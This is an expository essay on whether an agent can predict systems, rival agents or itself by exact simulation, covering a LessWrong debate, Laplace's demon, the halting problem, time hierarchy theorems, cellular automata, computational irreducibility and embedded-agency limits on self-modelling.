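# Prediction by simulation: whether an agent can simulate everything it meets, itself included

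## What it means to predict something by simulating it

An agent predicts a system by simulation when it runs an exact copy of the system on a computer, ahead of the original, and reads the original's future off the copy. Astronomers do something close to this with planets, and engineers do it with unbuilt wings. The method requires the system's rules, its starting state and a lot of computing, but no insight into why the system behaves as it does. It therefore seems to have no upper limit. An agent with a big enough computer might simulate a thermostat, then a chess program, then a rival agent as powerful as itself, and finally the whole world, including itself.

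Jacob Cannell (2010), in *Dreams of AIXI*, gave this idea about as strong a form as it can take. His post on the discussion site LessWrong starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans by the result, and which no real computer could run. Cannell took AIXI to show what intelligence amounts to at the limit: running candidate worlds and keeping those that match the observations. Human thought, on his account, is a cheap approximation to the same procedure. So any agent that grows powerful enough will simulate the world more and more exactly, whatever its goals, until its simulations come close to the detail of real universes. Further down the thread he cut the thesis to three words, "Intelligence is simulation". (He also concluded that we almost certainly live in such a simulation, but that takes further premises and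 the question of prediction can do without it.)

Cannell's second argument does not depend on AIXI. He held that no general method can work out the output of an arbitrary program on a given input more simply and quickly than the program itself does, because such a method would contradict known results about how much work computations require. On his view a mind is a kind of program, so the only way to know fully what it will do is to run it. Being able to do that would be a great advantage. With a perfect simulation of someone's chess program, he wrote, he would need only a few more lines of code to get a stronger one. With a perfect simulation of his opponent in the thread, he could try out millions of possible posts on the copy and publish the one that convinced it.

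That opponent, R. Hollerith, accepted the point about arbitrary programs but denied that much follows from it. Someone who examines a chess program wants to know whether it keeps to the rules and how often it wins. The owner of a banking program wants to know that it blocks unauthorised transactions and that no money vanishes. An agent that understands the code can establish these few properties by reasoning, without running it. Hollerith thought that a superintelligence would nearly always work that way. To demonstrate, he wrote a tiny program that adds up a list of numbers, said that he had never run it, and offered ten dollars to anyone who could make it fail. Another reader showed that it never stops if it is given a circular list, whose end leads back to its beginning. The episode supports both sides, since Hollerith had been too sure of code he had not tested, but the reader also found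 the fault by reasoning about the program without running it.

Another commenter objected on physical grounds. Cannell had asked his readers to imagine an infinite or near-infinite computer, which is impossible in a universe like ours because the cosmological horizon limits the bits available and cosmic evolution limits the time. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so a search through all of them exceeds these limits very early. The commenter doubted that our universe has room to simulate even all possible stars. Cannell replied that a machine can try the programs one after another and reuse the same memory, so the exponential growth is in time, not space. But he conceded the main point and agreed that no superintelligence would use pure AIXI. He now expected what he called Universal Approximate Simulation, which would use fine detail where it is worth the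 computation, such as in simulating human brains, and rough statistics for things like the weather, where exactness would take far more computation than it is worth.

That forecast is different and more believable. It also leaves Cannell and Hollerith closer together than their tone suggests, since both now have agents that compute only what they need. A later result also undermines the appeal to AIXI's optimality. One participant in the thread explained that AIXI is "optimal" in the sense that no other program does better in one possible world without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is optimal in this sense across the class of all computable environments, so AIXI's optimality gives no reason to think that the best minds are the ones that simulate. Cannell's second argument still stands, because it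 concerns full and certain knowledge of what a system will do, which doesn't depend on the size of the universe or the merits of AIXI.

### Laplace's intellect and the universal machine

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, in his *Essay on probabilities*, an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. For it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this intelligence, and that astronomy offered only a feeble idea of what it could do. His example was Halley's comet. Alexis Clairaut worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet's path and, after immense calculations, predicted that it would next come closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted this as a success,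 though the comet made its closest approach in the middle of March.

The thought experiment assumes determinism, the view that a system's rules and present state allow only one future. Modern physics does not obviously support this view. Charles Bennett wrote in slides for the HPC User Forum that even an omniscient God could not predict whether a particular radioactive atom will decay. A predictor can at best give the probability that it will. Wolpert (2024) points out in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* that computer scientists can still handle such systems by giving the simulating machine random bits. The machine then produces one possible history, which may not be the one that happens.

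Laplace had no account of what his intelligence would do with the data, but the theory of computation supplies one. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Wolpert suggests picturing a laptop whose memory someone can extend by any finite amount, as often as needed. A quantity is computable if some program that always finishes produces it.

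Whether the future of physical things is computable in this sense is an open question. Physicists broadly suppose that it is, a view called the physical Church-Turing thesis. Wolpert notes in its favour that nobody has proposed an experiment with a fully specified closed system whose measured outcome a computer could not, in theory, have worked out beforehand. But some researchers have designed, on paper, contrived physical systems whose behaviour no program can compute.

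Even if the thesis holds, it guarantees very little in practice, because "computable" means only that the program eventually finishes. Scott Aaronson writes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that, if certain ideas about quantum gravity are right, an ordinary computer could simulate the observable universe to high precision in about 2^(10^122) steps. That number has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

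### Simulation, approximation and proof

Wolpert found that the literature on simulated universes had never formally defined simulation, and he wrote a definition. In simplified form it runs as follows. Let *s* be the target's state now and *F*(*T*, *s*) its state after a further time *T*. A computer simulates the target if, for every *s* and every *T*, there is a way to set up the computer and a running time τ such that

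state of the computer at time *t* = ⟨*F*(*T*, *s*)⟩ for every *t* ≥ τ.

The angle brackets stand for the target's state encoded as a string of bits. The condition "for every *t* ≥ τ" means that the computer stops once it has the answer and keeps it. Wolpert normally also requires that a program can compute the set-up and the running time from *s* and *T*.

A thermostat illustrates the definition. Suppose it turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and the room gains half a degree a minute when the heater is on and loses half a degree a minute when it is off. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. A program that applies these rules minute by minute calculates 19.5 degrees, then 19, at which point the heater comes on, then 19.5 again. After ten steps, the program stops with its memory recording that the room is at 19 degrees and the heater has just switched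 on, which is the state of the real room after ten minutes.

Simulation in the strict sense reproduces the target's successive states. Wolpert's basic definition requires only the state at the chosen moment, although he also gives a version for a series of moments. A program can therefore satisfy the basic definition without simulating the target in the strict sense. This thermostat, for example, repeats itself every eight minutes, so after 1,000,002 minutes it is in the same state as after two. A program that used this fact would predict the state correctly while skipping a million states in between.

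A simulation is exact only at some stated level of detail. A copy of a chess program that matches it instruction for instruction is an exact simulation of the program, even though it leaves out every molecule of the chip. Cannell emphasized that simulating a computer's software perfectly takes vastly less computation than simulating its atoms. This is possible because the bits in a computer at one moment determine the bits at the next, and engineers work hard to keep it that way. The half-degree rule for a room fails when somebody opens a window, because the description left out something that affects the temperature. Such a calculation is an approximate model. It may be excellent, as Clairaut's was, but its errors can grow, and you can't tell from the calculation alone how large they have become.

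Proving something about a system is different from simulating it. The thermostat's rules imply that a room which starts between 19 and 21 degrees, in half-degree steps, will always stay in that range. The proof takes a sentence or two and covers every such starting temperature for all time, while a simulation covers one starting state for as long as it runs. But the proof doesn't establish what the temperature will be at noon.

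This was the main disagreement between Cannell and Hollerith. Cannell argued that a question about all of a program's inputs must take more work to answer than a question about one of them. He may well be right about a program chosen at random, but he is plainly wrong about the thermostat. Hollerith replied that competent designers choose programs they can understand, so the hard cases seldom come up. That is a fair answer for bank software, but it is less reassuring for a rival agent, which has no reason to make itself easy to understand and may have good reasons not to.

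### What prediction needs besides a simulation

Wolpert's definition places no upper limit on τ. A computer that takes a thousand years to work out tomorrow's weather simulates the weather, and does so perfectly. It just predicts nothing, since a prediction is a correct statement about the target's future that is available before the event. An agent that wants to predict by simulating therefore needs five things:

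1. The target's rules, complete at the chosen level of detail. For a program, this means its code.
2. The target's present state at the same level, including whatever it stores internally.
3. Enough memory to hold the rules, the state and the working.
4. An answer in time, which means that the simulation has to start early enough or run fast enough to finish before the event.
5. An outcome that the answer does not upset. If the target, or anything that acts on it, responds to the forecast, the forecast may become false by being known.

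Laplace gave his intelligence the first three: knowledge of all the forces, knowledge of every position, and sufficient vastness. He left out the other two but had little need of them, since his intelligence apparently takes no time to think and comets do not react to predictions. His intelligence is also an external predictor, one that stands outside the world it predicts. AIXI is external too. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* explains that AIXI's hypotheses assume a barrier between the agent and its environment, through which only observations and actions pass. Any agent we actually build will be an embedded predictor, a part of the world it is trying to predict, and its computing will take time and have side effects in that world.

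The thermostat meets all five requirements with ease. (Even here an embedded predictor should take care: if its computer stands in the same room, the waste heat will spoil the half-degree rule.)

The chess program is harder to predict, mostly because of the fourth condition. Its code and memory are finite and can be copied, and forecasts don't affect how it plays. But suppose it thinks for one minute per move, and the predictor has thirty legal moves and wants to see the reply to each. Running these simulations one after another on the same hardware takes half an hour, which few chess clocks allow. A machine a hundred times faster takes eighteen seconds. So Cannell's few extra lines of code give a player an advantage over that particular program if the player has much more computing power than the program does, but they don't obviously help against other opponents.

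Every item on the list becomes doubtful when the target is a rival agent of equal power. The rival can keep its code secret. Its state changes with everything it sees and remembers, so a copy made in the morning may be out of date by noon. Storing that state could take all of the predictor's memory, and running it could take all of the predictor's computing speed, leaving it unable to run ahead of the rival. The rival may also be simulating the predictor, and if it learns or guesses the forecast, it can do something else. An agent that simulates itself meets most of these difficulties too. Even Cannell wrote in the same thread that fully predicting one's own future state is impossible in principle.

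## The computing time an exact simulation takes

A simulation predicts an event only if it finishes before the event happens, so its usefulness depends on how much computing it takes to simulate each step of the target. Theorists usually measure this in steps of a Turing machine, the simplified computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. The machine has one or more tapes divided into squares, each holding a symbol, and a control unit that follows a fixed list of rules. At every step the control unit reads one symbol on each tape, overwrites it, moves each tape by at most one square and may change its internal state.

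To simulate another machine (the target), a universal machine stores the target's rules, the symbols on the target's tapes, and the target's current internal state on its own tapes. It looks up the rule that fits the current state and symbols, changes the recorded symbols as that rule requires, records the new state, and moves the marker for the reading position. Each cycle of this process reproduces one step of the target, and the number of steps the simulator takes per cycle is the slowdown. If the simulator has a separate tape available for each of the target's tapes, the slowdown stays below a fixed number however long the target runs.

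Simulation takes longer when the target has more tapes than the simulator, because the simulator has to store several tapes side by side on one. The target's reading positions drift apart, and if the simulator realigns the stored tapes after each step, simulating *n* steps can take about *n*² steps. Hennie and Stearns showed in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966) how a machine with two tapes can simulate them in a constant times *n* log *n* steps.

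Their method leaves most of the stored symbols where they are. The symbols that the target is reading sit in a "home" column, and on either side of it the simulator divides its tape into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more columns, each with some spare room. When one of the target's tapes moves, the simulator shifts a few symbols near home and puts the overflow into the nearest spare room. It rearranges a longer stretch only when that room is full. Rearranging as far out as area *i* takes a constant times 2^*i* steps, but happens at most once in every 2^(*i*−2) steps of the target. Each area therefore adds about the same number of simulator steps per target step, and a run of *n* target steps involves only about log₂ *n* areas. For a million steps that is roughly 20 areas, so the simulation takes some multiple of 20 million steps, whereas shifting all the symbols at every step could take some multiple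 of a trillion. Hennie and Stearns added that their method can't avoid the logarithmic factor in the worst case, which arises when a tape keeps moving in the same direction.

A badly chosen universal machine can be far slower. For decades the smallest known ones took exponentially longer than the programs they ran, and it seemed plausible that machines so small had to be that slow. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, survey the work, much of it their own, that reduced the slowdown from exponential to polynomial, in some cases to about *t*² steps for a program of *t* steps.

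### How much notice a faster machine gives

Suppose that the simulator's hardware is *r* times as fast as the target's and that the slowdown is *s*. Simulating *T* days of the target then takes *T* × *s*/*r* days, which leaves

notice = *T* × (1 − *s*/*r*).

With hardware ten times as fast and a slowdown of 2, the simulator needs one day to compute five, so it gives four days' notice of an event five days away. Other speeds give the following results for the same event and the same slowdown:

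| Speed of the simulator's hardware | Time to compute five days | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| same as the target's | 10 days | none (five days late) |
| 2 times | 5 days | none |
| 4 times | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 10 times | 1 day | 4 days |
| 100 times | 2.4 hours | 4.9 days |

A simulator that runs at the same speed as its target gives no advance notice even if the slowdown is 1, because the two then reach every state together. Beyond a certain point, extra speed adds little notice, because an event five days away can be predicted at most five days ahead.

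The formula assumes a constant slowdown. If the slowdown instead grows with the length of the run, as in Hennie and Stearns's two-tape simulation, a simulator with any fixed speed advantage eventually falls behind. With a slowdown of exactly log₂ *t*, a simulator ten times as fast as the machine it simulates falls behind after 1,024 steps. One that is a hundred times as fast falls behind only after 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, so this slowdown is a serious problem only for a simulator with a small advantage.

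The formula also assumes that the simulator has every input that will affect the target over those five days. Simulating a thermostat in a closed room requires no further input, but simulating a chess program requires its opponent's moves.

### The halting problem

A predictor that could skip steps would not need to be faster than the system it predicts. The most ambitious shortcut would be a method that inspects any program and determines how it ends, or at least whether it ends. Running the program may not answer the second question, because a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next one or never stop. Turing's diagonal argument proves that no method can answer it for every program.

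Suppose somebody has written a program *H* that takes the code of any program together with any input, always finishes, and reports correctly whether that program would finish on that input. Then it is easy to write another program, *D*, which takes a program's code *p* and does the following:

1. It runs *H* to find out whether *p* finishes when its input is its own code.
2. If *H* reports that *p* finishes, *D* goes into an endless loop.
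3. If *H* reports that *p* never finishes, *D* stops.

When *D* is run on its own code, it loops forever if *H* reports that it finishes, and stops if *H* reports that it never finishes. The report is wrong either way, so no such *H* exists.

People can still predict what *D* will do. If somebody offers an actual program as *H*, and it always gives some answer, anyone can run it on *D*, read the answer and know that *D* will do the opposite. The argument shows that each method fails on some program, but another method may predict that program correctly.

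For a machine with limited memory, the question is always answerable in principle, because the machine has a finite number of possible states and will repeat the same cycle forever once it returns to one. Wolfram (1985) makes this point about systems with a finite number of cells in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. But a memory of only 100 bits has 2^100 states, so a repeat may take impractically long to occur. For real machines, the practical question is therefore how long an answer takes.

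### Why no general method can fast-forward programs

Anyone can find out what a program outputs within *t* steps by running it for *t* steps. Suppose that a program *F* could always do this in half the time. It takes any program, any input and any number *t*, and reports in at most *t*/2 steps what the program outputs, provided that the program finishes within *t* steps. (If it doesn't, *F* may report anything.)

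The argument that ruled out *H* also rules out *F*. Suppose *F* exists. Then a program *D* can take any program's code, *n* symbols long, and use *F* with *t* = *n*² to find out what that program outputs when its input is its own code. *D* then outputs 1 if *F* reports 0, and 0 otherwise. Copying the code and computing *n*² takes a number of steps proportional to *n*, and *F* takes at most *n*²/2, so *D* finishes within *n*² steps if the code is long enough. Padding *D* with unused instructions makes its own code long enough. When *D* runs on that code, it finishes within *n*² steps, so *F* has to report its output correctly. But *D* outputs something different from what *F* reports, so *F* cannot exist.

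This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but every program might still have a shortcut of its own, which somebody could find by studying it. The time hierarchy theorem rules that out too, by showing that on some individual tasks no method saves much time. In Hennie and Stearns's version, if *U*(*n*) grows faster than *T*(*n*) log *T*(*n*), then, given mild conditions on *U*, some yes-or-no problem can be solved within *U*(*n*) steps on inputs of length *n*, but no program solves it within *T*(*n*) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in *n*³ steps but not in *n*². For an input of a thousand symbols, *n*³ is a billion steps and *n*² is a million.

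Hennie and Stearns used a simulator to construct such a problem. Their machine reads its input as a number that picks out one machine from a list of all two-tape machines. It simulates that machine on the same input, with a clock that stops everything after *U*(*n*) steps. If the simulation has finished by then, it gives the opposite answer. Any program that solved the problem in *T*(*n*) steps would have a two-tape version on the list. Adding zeros to the front of that version's number lengthens the input without changing which machine it picks out. At some length the simulation has time to finish, and the simulator gives the opposite answer to the program's.

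The gap between *T* and *U* is needed because the contradiction requires enough time to simulate the rival program. The earlier theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, required *U* to outgrow *T*² because its simulation squared the running time. Hennie and Stearns found a faster simulation, which let them prove a theorem with a smaller gap.

Cannell presumably had this kind of result in mind. He was right that no general method beats running an arbitrary program by more than a constant or logarithmic factor, but his conclusion about minds doesn't follow. The theorem proves that some tasks have no significant shortcut, using examples built for the purpose, but it doesn't show that predicting a mind, a market or a chess program is such a task. It also doesn't apply to a single run, because a program that has the answer stored can print it at once.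 Many programs have excellent shortcuts, such as the thermostat's eight-minute cycle.

### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Two simple cellular automata, Rule 90 and Rule 110, show how different the cases can be. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update together, each according to its own value and its neighbours' values. In these two, the cells form a single row and each holds 0 or 1.

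Under Rule 90 a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Suppose the row starts with a single 1 at position 0. A formula on the website Wolfram Science gives any later cell directly. The cell at position *n* after *t* steps is

C(*t*, (*n* + *t*)/2) mod 2 if *n* + *t* is even, and 0 otherwise.

Here C(*t*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *t*, and "mod 2" means that the cell is 1 if this number is odd. The number may be enormous, but there is no need to calculate it, because it is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *k* is in a place where *t* also has a 1.

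For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the start after a million steps, *k* is 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by nineteen zeros. A million in binary is 11110100001001000000, which also has a 1 in that place, so the cell is 1. This calculation compares two twenty-digit numbers instead of simulating a million steps. The number of 1s in the whole row can also be calculated from the digits. A million has seven 1s in binary, so the row has 2^7, or 128.

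The shortcut works for other starting rows too, because the patterns from separate cells combine by addition mod 2. After a million steps, each cell depends on only 128 cells of the starting row, whereas computing every earlier cell that could have affected it would take a trillion updates. According to *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata* (Moore, 1997), simulating *t* steps explicitly takes about *t*² operations on a serial computer or *t* on a parallel one, while predicting automata like Rule 90 takes only about *t* serially or log *t* in parallel.

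Rule 110 is hardly more complicated. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) writes that 0s become 1s "where the value to the right is a 1", and that 1s become 0s where both neighbours are 1. From a single 1, the first rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101 and 11111, each one cell longer on the left. Yet Cook had proved that Rule 110 is universal. If the starting row encodes a Turing machine and its data, with suitable repeating patterns on both sides, applying the rule repeatedly carries out the machine's computation.

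His construction seemed to need exponential time, so it revealed little about how hard the automaton is to predict in practice. Neary and Woods (2006) then proved, in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, that a polynomial number of steps is enough. Predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a serial computer can solve in polynomial time. If a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors could predict Rule 110 in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log *t*, parallel computers could solve all the other problems in this class similarly fast. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

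Some descriptions go further than the proof. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), for example, states that finding a cell of Rule 110 in a distant row requires simulating every step in sequence "without shortcuts". P-completeness doesn't establish that. It allows moderate savings, such as a parallel method that takes the square root of *t* steps. It also concerns arbitrary starting rows, and some particular rows are easier to predict. A row of all 0s never changes under Rule 110, so anyone can predict it without simulating any steps. Wolfram Science also notes that one can skip ahead for a limited number of steps wherever the row contains only a few well-separated structures.

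It seems safe to say that no formula as quick to compute as Rule 90's can cover every starting pattern of an efficient universal automaton. If a compact starting pattern can carry out any *t*-step program in a polynomial number of steps, such a formula would give the result of any long program after a short calculation on the digits of *t*, which would contradict the time hierarchy theorem.

### Computational irreducibility

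The physicist Stephen Wolfram bases a much broader claim on examples like Rule 110. In *A New Kind of Science*, he calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour without going through "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself. Rule 90 is reducible by this definition. Wolfram still counts a system as irreducible if the only savings are trivial, such as those from a rule that performs several steps at once, because the more complicated rule may take just as much effort. True reducibility usually saves much more computation, and his examples include automata in which 20 steps give the outcome of a million.

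Researchers have proved that irreducible tasks exist, at least up to the logarithmic factor in the time hierarchy theorem, and that some very simple systems are universal. The rest is conjecture, some of it well supported. Wolfram "strongly" suspects that no parallel method can predict Rule 110 or the more random-looking Rule 30 very quickly, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove this. When he wrote, Rule 30 had not even been proved universal.

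The boldest part of Wolfram's argument is the claim that irreducibility is common in nature. He derives it from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. He supports this empirical principle with many examples but no proof. He also found one class of systems that look complicated but are reducible. He suspects that such systems are very rare, but it is hard to see how anyone would know, since a system with an undiscovered shortcut looks just like a system with none.

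Gorard (2018), in *The Slowdown Theorem*, tried to prove the conjecture for physical systems. He imagines a system containing a computer that uses the supposed shortcut to predict the whole system's result, then forces a different one. He concludes that at least one physical system must be irreducible, which is much weaker than Wolfram's claim about nature in general. The conclusion also relies on a definition under which saving even one step makes a computation reducible, and the number of steps depends on the machine's design. Hennie and Stearns, for example, use a standard construction that packs several steps into one.

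Even if Wolfram is right about nature, an irreducible process can still be predicted. He argues that a predictor must "outrun" its target and must therefore be capable of more sophisticated computations. A predictor does have to outrun its target, but faster hardware is enough for that. The machine that gave four days' notice used no shortcut. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, so a predictor has to rely on being faster than its target. This is a minor limitation when the target is a thermostat but a serious one when it is a rival with an equally good computer.

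### The cost of comparing options

An agent choosing between actions has to simulate a separate future for each one, and the number of futures multiplies with every further decision. If the agent will have five exchanges with a rival and can pick from ten options each time, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences of choices. Each sequence needs its own run because the rival may react differently.

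On the machine from the earlier example, each run takes a day, so the whole set takes about 274 years. Saving the rival's state after each exchange avoids repeating the openings that several sequences share. This cuts the work from 500,000 simulated exchanges to 111,110, which still takes about 61 years. The four days' notice of the final outcome doesn't help, because the agent needs the result before its first move. A sixth exchange would multiply these figures by about ten.

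Cannell's plan to try out millions of posts on a copy of his opponent involves only one exchange, but it has the same problem. If the copy needs ten minutes to read a post and react, testing a million posts takes 19 years of simulated time, which this machine would need nearly four years to run.

Parallel hardware helps much more here than with a single long run. The 100,000 sequences don't depend on one another, so 100,000 copies of the machine could finish them in a day, whereas it isn't clear that any number of copies would speed up one run of an irreducible target. But each further exchange multiplies the hardware needed by ten.

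Complexity theory has a general version of this contrast. Running a cellular automaton forward from a known start takes polynomial time. Wolfram considers the reverse task of deciding whether any start leads to a desired pattern after a given number of steps. For universal automata this is in general NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. He presumes that solving it essentially requires testing every possible start, and the number of starts grows exponentially with their length. This too is a conjecture, since nobody has proved that NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly. An agent may also know enough about its rival to discard most options without simulating them, but it then relies partly on understanding the rival rather than only on simulating it.

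## Whether a model can fit inside the thing it models

Faster hardware lets a predictor finish its predictions earlier, but it doesn't help if the predictor lacks the memory to store its model. If it is modeling a thermostat or a chess program, adding memory solves the problem. The world that contains the agent is harder to model, because any memory the agent adds becomes part of what it has to model. This difficulty may not rule out an agent having an exact model of its own world.

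Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He isn't in the game, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. They argue that she must therefore be smaller than it, and so can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. *Embedded World-Models*, part of their online series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that "an agent can't fit inside its own head" because a fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the whole agent.

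The argument has four premises:

1. The agent is part of its world.
2. A part is smaller than the whole.
3. An exact model of something is at least as big as the thing itself.
4. The agent's model is part of the agent, so it is no bigger than the agent.

If all four premises are true in the same sense of "big", the agent's model is smaller than the world and can't be exact. A similar argument applies to self-models, since a complete one would leave no room in the agent for anything else. Whether the second and third premises are true depends on what "big" means, even though both sound obvious.

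### Three meanings of "bigger"

One system can be called bigger than another if it has more possible states. A memory of *n* bits has 2^*n* states, so each extra bit doubles the number. The agent is smaller than its world in this sense as long as anything outside the agent can vary.

A system may also be bigger because it takes longer to describe. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, also called algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of symbols and then stops:

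K(*x*) = the smallest |*c*| such that *U*(*c*) = *x*.

Here *U* is a universal machine, *c* is a program for it and |*c*| is the program's length. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The World Is Bigger!* that switching to a different universal machine changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" describes them. Most million-bit strings have no description that short, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

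A part can have a higher Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it) than the whole. A program of a few lines can print every string of a million bits in order, so the complete list has a very low complexity, but most of the strings on it need programs almost a million bits long.

The third possible meaning is that one system does more computing per second than another. The agent's processor is part of the world, so its computing is only part of what goes on there. This limits how fast the agent can run a model, but not whether it can store one.

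| Meaning of "bigger" | Is the agent smaller than its world? | Must an exact model be as big as its target? |
|---|---|---|
| More possible states | yes, if anything outside it can vary | only if it must be able to represent every possible state |
| Longer shortest description | not always | yes, by definition |
| More computing per second | yes | not for storage, though it may be needed for an answer in time |

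The argument needs a "yes" in both columns, and none of the three meanings supplies one without a condition. The first comes closest.

### Counting the states

Suppose a world consists of 13 bits, ten of which make up an agent. The agent has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states, and the world has 2^13, or 8,192. Each agent state must stand for exactly eight world states, because the three bits outside the agent can take eight values whatever the agent's own bits are.

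If each agent state encodes one complete description of the world, the agent has at most 1,024 descriptions, so at least 7,168 of the world's states have none. A cleverer code can change which states are left out but can't reduce the number below 7,168. The same arithmetic applies to a self-model. If the agent sets aside six of its ten bits to represent itself, those bits have 64 states, each of which must represent an average of 16 of the agent's 1,024 states.

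This limit matters to an agent that starts out knowing nothing and has to be ready for anything. Such an agent may still have a correct description of the state the world is actually in. If it always assumes the three outside bits are 000, it will be completely right in one case out of eight. Being right would normally be luck, but a law of nature could guarantee a correct description. If the outside bits are a display that always copies three of the agent's bits, the world only ever enters 1,024 of its 8,192 states, and the agent's own state determines everything else.

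### Breuer's theorem

Counting is less useful when the number of states is infinite. A particle that can be anywhere along a line has infinitely many possible positions, and two such particles have no more possible states than one when mathematicians compare the sets by cardinality. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves, without relying on counting, that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer.

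The proof starts from the fact that whatever the observer has found out must show up in its own state, as a memory or a pointer reading. Every state of the whole system includes one state of the observer. Since the whole also includes something besides the observer, at least two different states of the whole include the same observer state. In the 13-bit world, the agent's ten bits can be identical while the outside bits are 000 in one case and 001 in the other. The agent then has the same records in both cases and can't tell which is real. For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes this to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom, or independently variable quantities, than the whole.

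Breuer's result doesn't depend on how the system changes over time, so it covers classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or involve chance. One consequence in quantum physics is that an observer can't measure the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations between itself and an outside system.

The words "all" and "present" limit what the theorem implies for prediction. It guarantees that some pair of states looks the same from inside, but the difference between them may not matter to the agent, or the agent may know from the laws that one of them can't occur. The agent may also find out later what the state was. For example, if one of the outside bits feeds into the agent at the next step, the agent learns that bit's earlier value, although the bit may have changed by then.

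Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a related conclusion by a diagonal argument. He considered a property that an observer definitely has or lacks, and a second property, being able to observe the first one perfectly. If the observer could also observe the second property perfectly, one of its states would have to report correctly that it was not a perfect observer, but if that report were correct, it would be false. So no observer can perfectly observe its own complete state. A second observer could check the first, but would face the same problem with itself. Aerts adds that real observers may still be right about many things with high probability, though they can't confirm from the inside that an observation was perfect.

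In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, Svozil (2016) uses a version of Cantor's theorem to suggest that a system with more than one property can't express all of its own properties. The 10-bit agent, for example, has 1,024 states, and every set of those states defines a yes-or-no property, such as "the first bit is 1". That makes 2^1,024 properties, far too many for each to have its own state. A predictor seldom needs more than a handful of them, so this limit matters little for prediction.

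An observer can also need more particles than the separate system it measures. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) works out the requirements in a simplified, deterministic physics where each particle has a position and a momentum. If the observer starts in an exactly known state and its records consist only of its particles' positions, it needs two particles for every one it measures, because it has to store both the position and the momentum of each measured particle as positions.

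An observer with enough room for a full model may still be unable to learn everything that belongs in it. Gonda and colleagues also considered an observer that uses its entire state as its record but only half knows the starting state of its measuring apparatus. If its measurements give the same answer when repeated, this observer can learn at most half of the other system's variables. They found that the limits are generally stricter for predicting a system's later state than for reconstructing its earlier one.

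### Exact models that do fit

A world's rules can be far shorter than its state. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that John Conway published in 1970, the grid is infinite, but the whole rule fits in a sentence: a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Since the rules are deterministic, they fix every later state once someone specifies the start:

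K(state after *t* steps) ≤ K(rules) + K(starting state) + about log₂ *t*, plus a constant.

The last term is needed because the description has to include the number of steps, which takes about 20 bits for a million steps. So if the grid starts from a simple pattern, its state after a million steps still has a short description, however many cells are alive by then. An agent that had developed in the grid could store this description, and would then have an exact model of a world that is much larger than the agent and includes it.

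MIRI concedes this later on the same page as the line about the agent's head. An agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very approximately. Such an agent has logical uncertainty, meaning it doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. Someone who knows the rules of chess but not whether White can force a win has the same kind of uncertainty.

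The description is short only if the starting state is simple and nothing happens by chance. A random starting pattern of a million cells usually takes about a million bits to describe, and each coin toss that affects the world adds roughly one more. The agent also has to locate itself in the model, which takes about 40 bits for a cell in a grid of a million by a million. It has to work out the starting state too, but its observations can't distinguish all the possibilities, so it may have to guess that the simplest one that fits is true.

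Kolmogorov complexity also leaves out the memory a program uses while it runs. An agent with a short description of a huge state may not have enough memory to write it out, and may have to compute only the parts it needs, which can take an enormous amount of time. To find the value of one Game of Life cell after 20 steps, a computer can store the surrounding 41-by-41 square of cells and perform 10,660 updates. If it has too little memory for the square, it can work backwards from the final cell and recompute each earlier value whenever it needs it. Each step back multiplies the work by nine, so the computer must look up starting values about 1.2 × 10^19 times, which would take 385 years at a billion look-ups a second.

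Regular states take less memory to store. If 900 gigabytes of a rival agent's one-terabyte memory hold an encyclopedia that the predictor also has, the predictor needs to copy only the other 100 gigabytes and record where the encyclopedia goes. This saves memory only as long as the rival doesn't change its encyclopedia.

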